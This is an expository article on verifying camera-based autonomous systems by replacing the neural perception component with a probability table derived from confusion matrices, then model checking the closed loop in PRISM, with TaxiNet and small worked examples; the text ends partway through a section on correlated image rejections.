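# Probabilistic abstractions of neural perception for verifying autonomous systems

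## Why a verifier replaces the camera and the neural network

A probabilistic abstraction of perception is a table that replaces the camera and neural network when engineers check the safety of an autonomous vehicle. For each true state of the vehicle, the table gives the probability of each output the network might produce. Engineers combine the table with models of the vehicle's controller and motion. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the whole system fails, for example that an aircraft leaves its taxiway.

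The method belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that derives guarantees from a mathematical model of a system, whereas testing only samples the system's behaviour. Since about 2021, researchers have applied it to vehicles that steer by camera. A direct proof about such a vehicle would have to cover the neural network's inner workings and every image the camera might capture.

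### The closed loop

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, is a recurring example in this literature. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its case study. TaxiNet takes a 360 by 200 pixel colour image from a camera on the aircraft, passes it through 24 layers and outputs the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line (the cross-track error) and its angle in degrees to that line (the heading error).

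These outputs feed a loop. The aircraft's state is its true position and heading. The camera produces an image from that state, and the network estimates the state from the image. A controller uses the estimate to choose an action, either steering left, steering right or going straight. The dynamics, meaning how the aircraft moves in response, determine the next state from the current state and the action. The camera then takes another image, and the loop repeats. Because the controller has access only to the estimate, a wrong estimate can send the aircraft somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the camera takes the next image from there.

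Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position and heading into bins, regions that the model treats as single states, so that a computer could enumerate the model. Position has five bins (centre, near and far left, near and far right) and heading has three (straight, left, right). The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The industrial partner provided these limits.

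A perception error can grow as the control loop repeats. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead. The network identifies the position correctly but outputs "left" for the heading, an error it made on 30.4% of the straight-ahead images in the test data. The controller therefore steers right. In the model, the aircraft is now right of the centre line and points right. If the network next identifies both position and heading correctly, the controller steers left and straightens the aircraft. If the network instead outputs "centre" for the position and "left" for the heading, the controller steers right again and the heading passes the 35-degree limit.

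### What a proof about the network leaves open

Existing tools can prove properties of neural networks. A typical one is local robustness, which means that no change to a given image smaller than some distance alters the network's answer. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use this property as a run-time check but state that such methods cannot establish properties of the whole system. A network can be locally robust at an image that it classifies wrongly, and a proof about one image does not show where the aircraft will be when the camera takes the next one. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, also point out that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for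 most realistic ones.

It is also unclear what property of the perception system one would prove. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, draw on earlier work to argue that nobody can realistically specify human-like recognition in terms of pixels. A requirement on the whole vehicle, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles, can be written in one line.

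Counting the network's errors is not enough to verify the system, because the harm an error does depends on the controller. Badithela and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for another object, the car still slows down, which helps it stop in time once the network recognizes the pedestrian. If the network outputs "empty", the car speeds up. Both mistakes lower the network's accuracy by the same amount. Tuning the network does not solve the problem either. Higher recall, the share of actual pedestrians that the network detects, made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none, which violated another requirement.

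For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.39% on position bins and 69.99% on heading bins. These low accuracies do not by themselves give the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Many of the errors confuse neighbouring bins, and the control loop has chances to recover from them.

### What lies between a state and its image

Even for a network small enough to analyse, a proof would need a description of the images the network could receive in each state. The state of the taxiing aircraft is two numbers, while a TaxiNet image consists of 216,000 colour values. Most of what determines those values is missing from the state, including the light, the weather, the surface of the taxiway and any passing sensor fault. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), who study vision-based landing in *NNLander-VeriF*, name the lack of mathematical models connecting the system's state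 to its camera images as a central challenge.

Researchers can get exact results by fixing the 3D scene. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, verifies a vehicle's trajectories in a given scene by finding regions within which the camera's images are identical. The guarantee is strong but covers only that scene. Other groups bound the network's estimation error or train a second network to generate the images. Most of those methods give a yes-or-no answer, while the probabilistic approach gives a number.

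### One table in place of both

The probabilistic approach gives up on describing the images. It treats the camera and the network as a single unit with a state going in and a state estimate coming out, and it models only the relation between the two. Write *c*(*s*) for the distribution of images that the camera can produce in state *s*, and *p* for the network. The probabilistic abstraction α is then

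α(*s*, *ŝ*) = Pr [ *p*(img) = *ŝ* ], with img drawn from *c*(*s*).

α(*s*, *ŝ*) is the probability that an image taken in state *s* leads the network to output the estimate *ŝ*. For each state, α gives a distribution over estimates. Although α is defined using images, its only inputs are a state and an estimate, so the verifier never needs an explicit formula for *c*. Running the network on labelled images from each state is enough to estimate α.

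Păsăreanu and colleagues use one table of 25 entries for position and another of 9 for heading, so 34 probabilities replace the camera, the 24-layer network and the weather. The tables would be the same size even if the network had a thousand times as many parameters.

A neural network always produces the same output for the same image, so the randomness in its estimates comes from the surroundings. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) models every component of the loop, including the sensor, as a deterministic function. The sensor's function has two inputs, the state and a variable *e* that stands for everything else about the surroundings. The value of *e* varies randomly according to an unknown distribution *E*. For example, an aircraft at the same spot at noon and at dusk yields two different images and perhaps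 two different estimates. The table records how often each estimate occurs across *E*.

α therefore describes the network in a particular mix of circumstances. If the aircraft moves to an airport with more night traffic, α changes even though the network's weights stay the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not shift over time and that the test images are independent draws from it. Much of the later work on the method is aimed at relaxing these assumptions.

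### Markov models and the programs that check them

With α in place, every part of the loop is finite, and the loop becomes a Markov chain. A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities sum to one and depend only on the current state. In the taxiing model, the published table and controller rules give an aircraft at "centre, straight" a 0.61 probability of staying as it is, 0.27 of ending up right of the line and pointing right, and 0.12 of ending up left and pointing left. The calculation multiplies probabilities as if errors in position and heading were independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues adopt to keep the model small.

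A reachability property concerns the probability that the system ever enters a given set of states, or enters it within a given number of steps. For an aircraft that turns too far, the query reads P=? [F he = −1], where F means "eventually" and −1 is the code for a heading beyond the limit. Within two steps the answer can be worked out by hand. The aircraft must first drift right, with probability 0.27, and the controller must then steer right again, which has a probability of about 0.037 from that state. The product is roughly 0.01. (This is a fact about a coarse model in which one wrong turn shifts the aircraft by a whole bin, and nobody should take it for the failure rate of a real aircraft.)

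Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities, exactly or numerically, over all paths of the model. For a limited number of steps, the checker starts from a distribution over states and multiplies it by the matrix of transition probabilities once per step. For an unlimited number, it solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Simulation instead estimates the answer from sampled runs and may miss a rare path to failure. Two tools, PRISM and Storm, recur in this field, and Badithela and colleagues note that such tools have handled Markov chains with billions of states.

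When no probability is available for part of the system, a Markov decision process (MDP) can be used, which adds choices to a Markov chain without assigning them probabilities. The manual for the PRISM model checker recommends MDPs for decisions that a designer wants to optimise and for unknown environments. Suppose that floodlights along the taxiway may be on or off at any step and nobody can say how often, and that the network gets the heading wrong 5% of the time with the lights on and 40% with them off. A Markov chain would need a probability for the lights being on. With an MDP, the checker computes the highest probability of failure under any pattern of switching.

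In an interval MDP, each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. This suits a table estimated from a limited number of images, and the PRISM tutorial gives experimental estimation with confidence intervals as the typical use. In an example from the PRISM manual, a variable stays at 0 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and moves to 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that it has reached 1 within two steps is then at least 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and at most 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The manual explains that answering a query on an interval MDP requires choosing both how to resolve the open choices and which probabilities to pick from the intervals. For a safety guarantee, the verifier assumes the worst case for both.

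### How the approach developed

Badithela and colleagues developed an early version in 2021. They started from the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier labels each true class as each output class, which machine-learning engineers already compute. For each state, their algorithm goes through the network's possible outputs, looks up what the controller would do in response to each, and adds the probability of that output to the corresponding transition of a Markov chain. They applied it to the car and the pavement, on a road of 65 cells, and used Storm to compute the probability that the car meets its requirements. The analysis assumed that whatever was on the pavement stayed there and that the entries of the confusion matrix were exact.

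In February 2022, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues introduced DeepDECS in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. The method searches for a controller that meets its requirements despite the network's errors, whereas Badithela and colleagues had checked an existing controller. In the running example of the 2024 journal version, a mobile robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing its journey without a collision, and DeepDECS also looks for the best trade-off between safety and travel time.

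DeepDECS also builds separate confusion matrices for inputs that pass a check at run time and inputs that fail it. A check on the network's calibrated confidence passed 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network wrongly predicted a collision for 5% of the inputs that passed and 50% of those that failed. A controller that has the result of the check can take this difference into account.

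In the 2023 TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues returned to the simpler task of checking an existing controller, this time with camera images from an industrial system. They kept the run-time check, now using it to reject suspect images. They also added confidence intervals for the computed failure probability, because the entries of the table are estimates.

Since 2025, researchers have addressed the assumptions behind the single table. Watson, Alur and colleagues found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that TaxiNet estimated heading with 91.25% accuracy on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, and they built a separate table for each operating condition. Peper and colleagues put intervals around the perception probabilities, producing an interval MDP, and estimated how likely a new environment is to fall within those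 intervals. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing surroundings by measuring the network's errors again and synthesising a new controller when the network is updated.

The intervals, first used for offline analysis, have since been used in running systems. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use them to build a shield, a component that blocks actions too likely to be unsafe given everything the network has output so far. They tested it on TaxiNet and three other benchmarks. The version with a guarantee was practical only on the smaller models. A version based on sampling needs less computation and worked on larger models, but it lacks the guarantee.

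## Building the probability table from labelled images

All of these methods start from a table of perception probabilities. To build it, engineers divide the state into bins, collect images whose true state they know, run the network on every image and count how often it gives each estimate for each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability of that estimate in that state. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the bins, the data and the layout of the table.

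### Dividing the state into bins

An aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading vary continuously, but a probability table has a finite number of rows. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divided the 16-metre range of safe positions into five equal bins and the 70-degree range of safe headings into three nearly equal ones.

| Variable | Bin | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Far left | −8.0 m to −4.8 m |
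| Position | Near left | −4.8 m to −1.6 m |
| Position | Centre | −1.6 m to 1.6 m |
| Position | Near right | 1.6 m to 4.8 m |
| Position | Far right | 4.8 m to 8.0 m |
| Heading | Left | −35.0° to −11.67° |
| Heading | Straight | −11.67° to 11.66° |
| Heading | Right | 11.66° to 35.0° |

Anything beyond these limits is a failure, and the model stops there, so the table needs no row for it. The table has no column for it either, because TaxiNet's outputs always fall within the limits, even when the aircraft has left the taxiway.

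TaxiNet is a regression network, so it outputs numbers (metres and degrees), not classes. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn it into a classifier by applying the same limits to its outputs. On average the network is off by 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading, but after binning, an error counts only if it puts the estimate in a different bin from the true value. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line, an output of 1.7 metres right falls in the wrong bin, while an output of 1.5 metres left is off by 3 metres but counts as correct. Ignoring errors within a bin does no harm in the TaxiNet model, because the modelled controller takes the same action for every estimate in that bin. A controller that steers in proportion to the estimated distance would need more detail than the table holds, and Păsăreanu and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

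The placement of the bin boundaries affects the probabilities considerably. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a TaxiNet table with three position bins instead of five. Its heading probabilities match those in the five-bin study, so both presumably use the same data. With three bins, the network puts 96.2% of the middle-bin images in the correct bin, compared with 84.2% with five. For the two outer bins, the figures are 31.9% and 60.2%. Wider bins provide more images for each row, but they average over positions where the network may perform quite differently.

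### From counts to probabilities

The entry α(*s*, *ŝ*) is a probability over images, namely the share of all the images the camera might take in state *s* that would lead the network to output *ŝ*. Nobody can collect all those images, so engineers estimate the share from a sample. Let *C*(*s*, *ŝ*) be the number of labelled images with true state *s* for which the network outputs *ŝ*. These counts form the confusion matrix, and the estimate is

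α(*s*, *ŝ*) ≈ *C*(*s*, *ŝ*) / Σ *C*(*s*, *ŝ*′), where the sum runs over all estimates *ŝ*′.

If the images for state *s* are drawn independently from the distribution of images the camera might take there, the shares approach the true probabilities as the number of images grows. With a finite number of images, the shares have sampling error.

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images for TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained the following counts for heading, shown here with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

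| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0.000) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The first row covers the 7,035 images taken while the aircraft pointed straight ahead (coded as heading 0). The network identified 4,748 of them correctly, which gives a probability of 0.675. The network is much better at recognising an aircraft that points left than one that points right, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position.

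The true probability behind the zero in the second row may not be zero. In the model, the network can never mistake a left heading for a right one, but the data show only that this did not happen in 2,101 images. For position, Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network does not mistake one side of the centre line for the other, but the counts in their appendix include eight such mistakes, four in each direction, among 7,024 images taken away from the centre. They suggest that a formal proof about the network could guarantee that a zero entry is correct.

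### Why each true state needs its own total

At every step, the system is in some true state, and the model checker needs a probability for each output the network might give there. Those probabilities must sum to one, which is why the division uses the row total.

Dividing by the column total would instead give the probability of a heading given the network's output. The network output "left" for 4,360 images, and the aircraft pointed left in 2,010 of them, so the network's precision for "left" was 46%. Precision depends on the mix of images in the data set. If Boeing had supplied ten times as many images of left-pointing aircraft and the network had performed just as well on them, the precision would have risen to about 90%, while the row entry would have stayed at 0.957.

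Engineers can therefore collect as many images of each state as they like, for instance by photographing the edge of the taxiway far more often than aircraft visit it. Within each state, however, the images should show the same mix of conditions as in operation. If a tenth of the images taken at the edge will show a wet surface in operation, a tenth of the sample images from the edge should too.

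The usual summary scores do not contain enough information to fill the table. Overall accuracy on heading is 69.99%, the average of the three correct-identification rates (0.675, 0.957 and 0.516) weighted by the number of images in each row. Many different tables have that average. Recall is more useful because the recall for each heading is the diagonal entry of its row, but it does not show how the errors divide between the other two headings. Among straight-ahead images, "left" errors outnumber "right" errors by more than fourteen to one, and this imbalance pushes the modelled aircraft to the right.

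Accuracy, precision and recall together still do not uniquely determine a three-class table. The following matrix has the same row totals, column totals and diagonal as the real one, so it has the same accuracy, precision and recall for every heading.

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,230 | 57 |
| Left | 0 | 2,010 | 91 |
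| Right | 835 | 120 | 1,017 |

Now suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and points left, so steering further left is a failure. With the real matrix and the published controller rules, the controller steers left with probability 0.6%. With the altered matrix, the probability is 4.3%, because the 91 errors in the second row are now cases where the network outputs "right" when the aircraft points left.

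### Separate tables or a joint one

Păsăreanu and colleagues use separate tables for position and heading. They therefore assume that the heading estimate depends only on the true heading, not on the aircraft's position, and that errors in the two estimates are independent. They note that a single table covering both would be more precise.

The joint table has a row for each of the 15 combinations of position and heading and a column for each of the 15 possible estimates, for a total of 225 entries. The two separate tables together have 34 entries. Each row of the joint table would be estimated from an average of about 740 of the 11,108 images, and some rows from far fewer. For example, only 398 images show the aircraft on the far left, and these would be split among three headings.

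Watson and colleagues built joint tables for TaxiNet, and the excerpts they print can be used to test the independence assumption. Among their bright images of an aircraft pointing straight ahead, there were 1,038 in which the aircraft was in the centre bin and the network output "centre". The network output "left" for the heading in 44 of these, or 4%. In another 87, the aircraft was in the near-left bin and the network wrongly output "centre". It output "left" for the heading in 39 of these, or 45%. If the assumption held, the two percentages would be about equal.

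This dependence happens to help. An aircraft left of the line should steer right, and the 2023 controller does steer right when the estimate is "centre, left". The two errors cancel, and separate tables would probably understate how often that happens. Elsewhere, errors that occur together could just as well compound, so it is hard to predict which way separate tables would bias the result without the joint counts. With enough images, the joint table seems clearly preferable.

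### Estimates that differ from the state

The TaxiNet tables are square, with the same bins for the rows and columns. Watson and colleagues dropped this restriction because a network may estimate only some aspects of the state. They let the estimates come from any finite set *Y*, and the table gives the probability of each *y* in *Y* for each true state. They compute these probabilities with the same estimator as before.

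Peper and colleagues, for example, use the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. The state consists of position and velocity. The network estimates only the position, from an image of the scene, and the controller receives the true velocity directly, so the table needs columns only for position estimates.

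Merging estimates that lead to the same action can also make sense. The TaxiNet controller treats "far left" and "near left" identically, and likewise on the right, so a joint table could combine the 15 possible estimates into 9 columns without changing any result. The rows have to stay separate because an aircraft on the far left is closer to the edge than one on the near left. Merging also gives a fairer picture of the network. According to the position counts, it correctly identifies only 25% of the far-left images, but it outputs one of the two left bins for 62% of them.

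### Tables for object detectors

An object detector outputs a labelled box for each object it finds in an image. This complicates the counting, since an image can contain any number of objects and the detector can miss some of them. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) propose two changes to the confusion matrix to handle this. They return to their example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing and must not stop otherwise.

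One change is to build a separate matrix for each range of distances, because detectors do better on nearby objects. A single matrix would apply the same miss rate to a pedestrian 5 metres away and one 80 metres away. Using separate matrices makes distance part of the state in α, with separate rows for each range.

The other change is that Badithela and colleagues count images instead of objects. An ordinary matrix counts objects, so it records four misses if the detector finds one pedestrian in a group of five, even though the car would still stop. They label each image with the logical propositions that are true of it, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". Two propositions give four possible labels: pedestrian only, obstacle only, both and neither. The choice of propositions depends on the planner, the part of the software that decides how the car should act. If the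 car responded differently to bicycles, the matrix would need a proposition about bicycles.

They tested this on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, using 85 street scenes of 20 seconds each from the nuScenes driving data set. The counts below come from the revised version of the paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), and cover objects within 10 metres of the car. The paper's table has the true classes in the columns and so divides by column totals. The table below has them in the rows, like the TaxiNet table.

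| Truly present | Output: pedestrian | Output: obstacle | Output: both | Output: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 22 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 81 |
| Obstacle only | 0 | 158 | 0 | 310 | 468 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,722 | 2,722 |

The detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%) when they were counted as individual objects. When the count was by proposition, it recognised that there was a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 pedestrian-only images (27%). Splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the computed probability that the car meets its requirements at low speeds, and labelling by proposition raised it further. The probabilities were still low, at around 20% for a car with the lowest maximum speed. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which was trained on a different data set and used only camera images, and to the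 lack of object tracking between frames. The probability came close to 1 when they generated random matrices in which the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

The last row of the table makes the detector look better than it is, because Badithela and colleagues left out any detection where the human annotators had marked nothing. The table therefore cannot contain a false alarm on an empty road. In the resulting model, the car never brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, although one of its requirements is not to stop without reason. To check that requirement, the table would have to count false alarms.

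Distance affects newer detectors as well as old ones. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measured various state-of-the-art models in four conditions, from clear daylight to a rainy night. It multiplied the detector's confidence by how well its box overlapped the true one. Both the average and the spread of this score changed with distance, so a single detection rate for all distances would still be misleading.

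### What data and access the method needs

For every state in the model, engineers need images reliably labelled with the true state. The labels usually come from a source other than the network under test. In the nuScenes experiment, human annotators supplied the class of each object and a laser scanner supplied its distance. A simulator can supply the true state directly. Watson and colleagues used one for a model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner, and generated 1,000 scans for each state in each type of track segment. Peper and colleagues instead record complete runs of the system, with the true and estimated state at each step. These runs show how the system operates in practice, but they contain few examples of states it seldom enters, which are likely to include states close to failure.

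The images should not come from the network's training set, since the network will usually perform better on those than on new ones. Watson and colleagues generated a second set of scans for the evaluation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* goes further and reserves a data set for the confusion matrix alone, separate from the training, validation and test sets.

Access to the network can be limited to running it. Păsăreanu and colleagues need only black-box access, which means that they feed in images and read the outputs without seeing the weights or the training data. They do not need the camera either, once they have the images. A supplier could thus keep its network secret and still let a customer or regulator build the table. (The run-time guard in the TaxiNet study is an exception, because it inspects the values of individual neurons.)

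The size of the table is the number of states times the number of possible estimates, so it grows with the detail of the state, not the size of the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues left the aircraft's speed out of their model for simplicity. Adding speed in four bins would increase the number of states from 15 to 60, and a joint table would need enough labelled images for each state's row.

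## Model checking the closed loop

Once the probability table is ready, engineers combine it with the controller and the dynamics, which they can usually write down exactly.

### From the table to transition probabilities

Watson and colleagues write the controller as a function *g*, which turns an estimate *y* into an action, and the dynamics as a function *f*, which turns a state and an action into the next state. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ in one pass of the control loop is then

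*P*(*s*, *s*′) = Σ α(*s*)(*y*), summed over all estimates *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′.

Here α(*s*)(*y*) is the table's entry for true state *s* and estimate *y*. (Their printed formula has *f*(*g*(*y*)), although they define *f* on both state and control.) The formula expresses the procedure Badithela and colleagues used in 2021, which adds each estimate's probability to the transition that the controller's response causes.

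For example, suppose the taxiing aircraft is on the centre line but pointing right, as happens in the TaxiNet model when it steers back from the left. The network can produce 15 different estimates, and the controller can take three actions. The published tables and controller rules give the following probabilities.

| Action | Estimates that lead to it | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
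| Steer left | "Centre, right"; right of the line and "straight" or "right" | 0.57 | Centre, straight |
| Go straight | "Centre, straight"; "left of the line, right"; "right of the line, left" | 0.34 | Near right, pointing right |
| Steer right | "Centre, left"; left of the line and "straight" or "left" | 0.09 | Heading beyond 35° (failure) |

Steering left is the correct action here. Nearly a quarter of its probability comes from estimates that wrongly place the aircraft right of the line. These errors are harmless in this state because they lead to the same action as a correct estimate.

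The formula assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for a simulated taxiing robot. In its model, wind or an actuator error can turn a command to go straight into a left or right turn. Each estimate's probability is then multiplied by the probability that the resulting action leads to *s*′.

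### A three-state example

A smaller model can be solved by hand. A vehicle is at the centre of its lane, at the edge or off the road. The network outputs either "centre" or "edge", and it errs with probability 0.1 at the centre and 0.2 at the edge. The controller holds course if the output is "centre" and steers if it is "edge".

At the centre, holding course keeps the vehicle there, while steering takes it to the edge. At the edge, steering returns it to the centre, while holding course takes it off the road. A correct estimate therefore always leads to the centre, and an error always moves the vehicle one step outward. Each action has a different result at the centre than at the edge, so *f* needs the state as well as the action.

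The transition probabilities are as follows.

| From | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes "off" an absorbing state, one that the vehicle never leaves. The probability of being off after three moves is therefore the probability of having gone off at any point during them.

Starting at the centre, the vehicle has the following probabilities of being in each state.

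| Moves | Centre | Edge | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.873 | 0.089 | 0.038 |

Each row is calculated from the one above. For the third move, the probability of being off is the previous 0.02 plus 0.09 × 0.2 from the edge, or 0.038.

The failure probability grows with the number of moves, reaching about 0.42 after 30. The vehicle fails after 55 moves on average. Over an unlimited run it fails with probability 1, as does any finite model in which failure remains possible from every state. Scarbro and colleagues note that this is often the case for real agents, including the taxiing system. A useful query about the failure probability therefore needs a time limit.

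### Why some rows matter more than others

The error probability is *a* at the centre and *b* at the edge. The vehicle can leave the road within three moves in two ways. It can err on its first two moves, with probability *ab*, or make one correct move and then err twice, with probability (1 − *a*)*ab*. The total probability is *ab*(2 − *a*).

Raising *a* by 0.05 increases the failure probability from 0.038 to 0.0555, while raising *b* by 0.05 increases it only to 0.0475. The gap widens if the network is more accurate at the centre. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is still 0.2, the failure probability is 0.0040. One more percentage point of error in the centre row nearly doubles it to 0.0079, which is about twenty times the increase from one more percentage point at the edge, where it rises to 0.0042.

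A failure requires an error in both states, so the two error probabilities multiply. A change in one is scaled by the size of the other, which makes the result more sensitive to changes in the row with the smaller error probability, even though the network performs better there. A small miscount in the centre row during data collection can therefore make the result badly wrong. Proportional changes matter about equally in both rows, since halving either error probability roughly halves the result.

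Larger models have no such short formula, but software can compute the same sensitivities. In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) calculate the partial derivative of a model's result with respect to each uncertain transition probability. For models with thousands of uncertain probabilities, their method can pick out just the few with the largest derivatives. They ran it on models with over a million states and used it to guide a learning procedure. For a perception table, the derivatives would show which rows most need more images.

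### The PRISM encoding

In PRISM's modelling language, a model consists of variables and commands. A command has a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. The three-state example can be written like this:

```
dtmc
const int N;                // number of moves allowed
module vehicle
  s   : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 centre, 1 edge, 2 off
  est : [0..1] init 0;      // 0 "centre", 1 "edge"
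  act : [0..1] init 0;      // 0 hold course, 1 steer
  pc  : [0..2] init 0;      // whose turn it is
  k   : [0..N] init 0;      // moves made so far

  // perception: one line per row of the table
  [] pc=0 & s=0 & k<N -> 0.9:(est'=0)&(pc'=1) + 0.1:(est'=1)&(pc'=1);
  [] pc=0 & s=1 & k<N -> 0.2:(est'=0)&(pc'=1) + 0.8:(est'=1)&(pc'=1);

  // controller: uses est, never s
  [] pc=1 -> (act'=est)&(pc'=2);

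  // dynamics
  [] pc=2 & s=0 & act=0 -> (s'=0)&(pc'=0)&(k'=k+1);
  [] pc=2 & s=0 & act=1 -> (s'=1)&(pc'=0)&(k'=k+1);
  [] pc=2 & s=1 & act=0 -> (s'=2)&(pc'=0)&(k'=k+1);
  [] pc=2 & s=1 & act=1 -> (s'=0)&(pc'=0)&(k'=k+1);

  // stop when off the road or out of moves
  [] pc=0 & (s=2 | k=N) -> true;
endmodule
```

The program counter `pc` makes perception, control and dynamics run in turn, so the controller always acts on the newest estimate. With N set to 3, the query P=? [F s=2] gives 0.038.

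Each move of the vehicle takes three PRISM steps, one for each value of `pc`. A time limit in the query, such as "within three steps", would count PRISM steps and allow only one move. The separate counter `k` avoids this.

Watson and colleagues use the same three turns. The TaxiNet model by Păsăreanu and colleagues has five, one each for the run-time guard, the position estimate, the heading estimate, the controller and the dynamics. A sixth value of the counter marks a failed run. The two perception turns draw position and heading separately, which implements the independence assumption.

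### The TaxiNet analysis

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability of exceeding each of two safety limits, 8 metres from the centre line and 35 degrees of heading. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. A constant N sets the time limit. The move counter starts at 1 and the aircraft can move only while the counter is below N, so N = 30 allows 29 moves.

With perfect perception, the published controller never takes the modelled aircraft from a safe state to a failure. Checking the 15 safe states in the code confirms this. All of the computed failure probability therefore comes from perception errors.

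PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to check the first property at N = 30 for the version of the model with a run-time guard, and other queries took about as long. This speed is unsurprising because the model has only 15 safe states. Computing confidence intervals was much slower and was limited to N = 4.

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities without printing the values, but those for the first few moves can be calculated from their tables. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves: a wrong turn, then two moves in which the controller fails to correct it. Multiplying the table entries along each three-move path and adding the results gives a probability of about 0.009. Over 99% of this comes from aircraft that leave on the right, because the network's frequent "left" errors make the controller steer right, and the network then often fails to recognise that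 the aircraft points right.

### Adding a run-time guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues built the run-time guard that rejects suspect images by running a tool called Prophecy on a separate set of 5,554 images. Prophecy found patterns of neuron values associated with large errors (more than 1 metre or 5 degrees). One pattern, consisting of eight thresholds on neuron values, matched 755 images, and the network made a large error on all of them.

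If an image matches one of the selected patterns, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

The guard requires a new perception table, because the controller now receives only estimates from images that pass. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, and Păsăreanu and colleagues recounted the network's outputs on these alone. Accuracy rose from 69.99% to 76% for heading and from 62.39% to 65.78% for position, but not every row of the table improved.

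| True state | Correct, all images | Correct, passing images |
|---|---|---|
| Heading straight | 0.675 | 0.727 |
| Heading left | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Heading right | 0.516 | 0.632 |
| Position near left | 0.368 | 0.439 |
| Position near right | 0.658 | 0.628 |

When the aircraft is slightly right of the line, the network outputs "centre" for 36.9% of the images that pass the guard, compared with 33.9% of all images. The aircraft tends to drift right in this model, so the guard could raise accuracy without reducing failures. Model checking shows that, in this model, the guard lowers the failure probability for both properties. In the calculation for the first three moves, the probability of leaving the taxiway falls from about 0.009 to 0.004. The better recognition of right-pointing headings outweighs the increase in incorrect "centre" outputs.

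The guard also adds a step to the model, in which the image passes with probability 0.821 and the cycle continues, or the system takes another image with probability 0.179. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a third query to compute the probability of aborting and found it to be very small.

They use the same pass probability in every state, although they mention that separate ones would be more precise. In their data, 95% of the images pass when the aircraft points left, but only 79% when it points straight ahead and 81% when it points right.

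### When repeated readings fail together

In the model, each image has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether earlier images passed. Ten rejections in a row then have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This independence assumption is the main reason the abort probability is so small.

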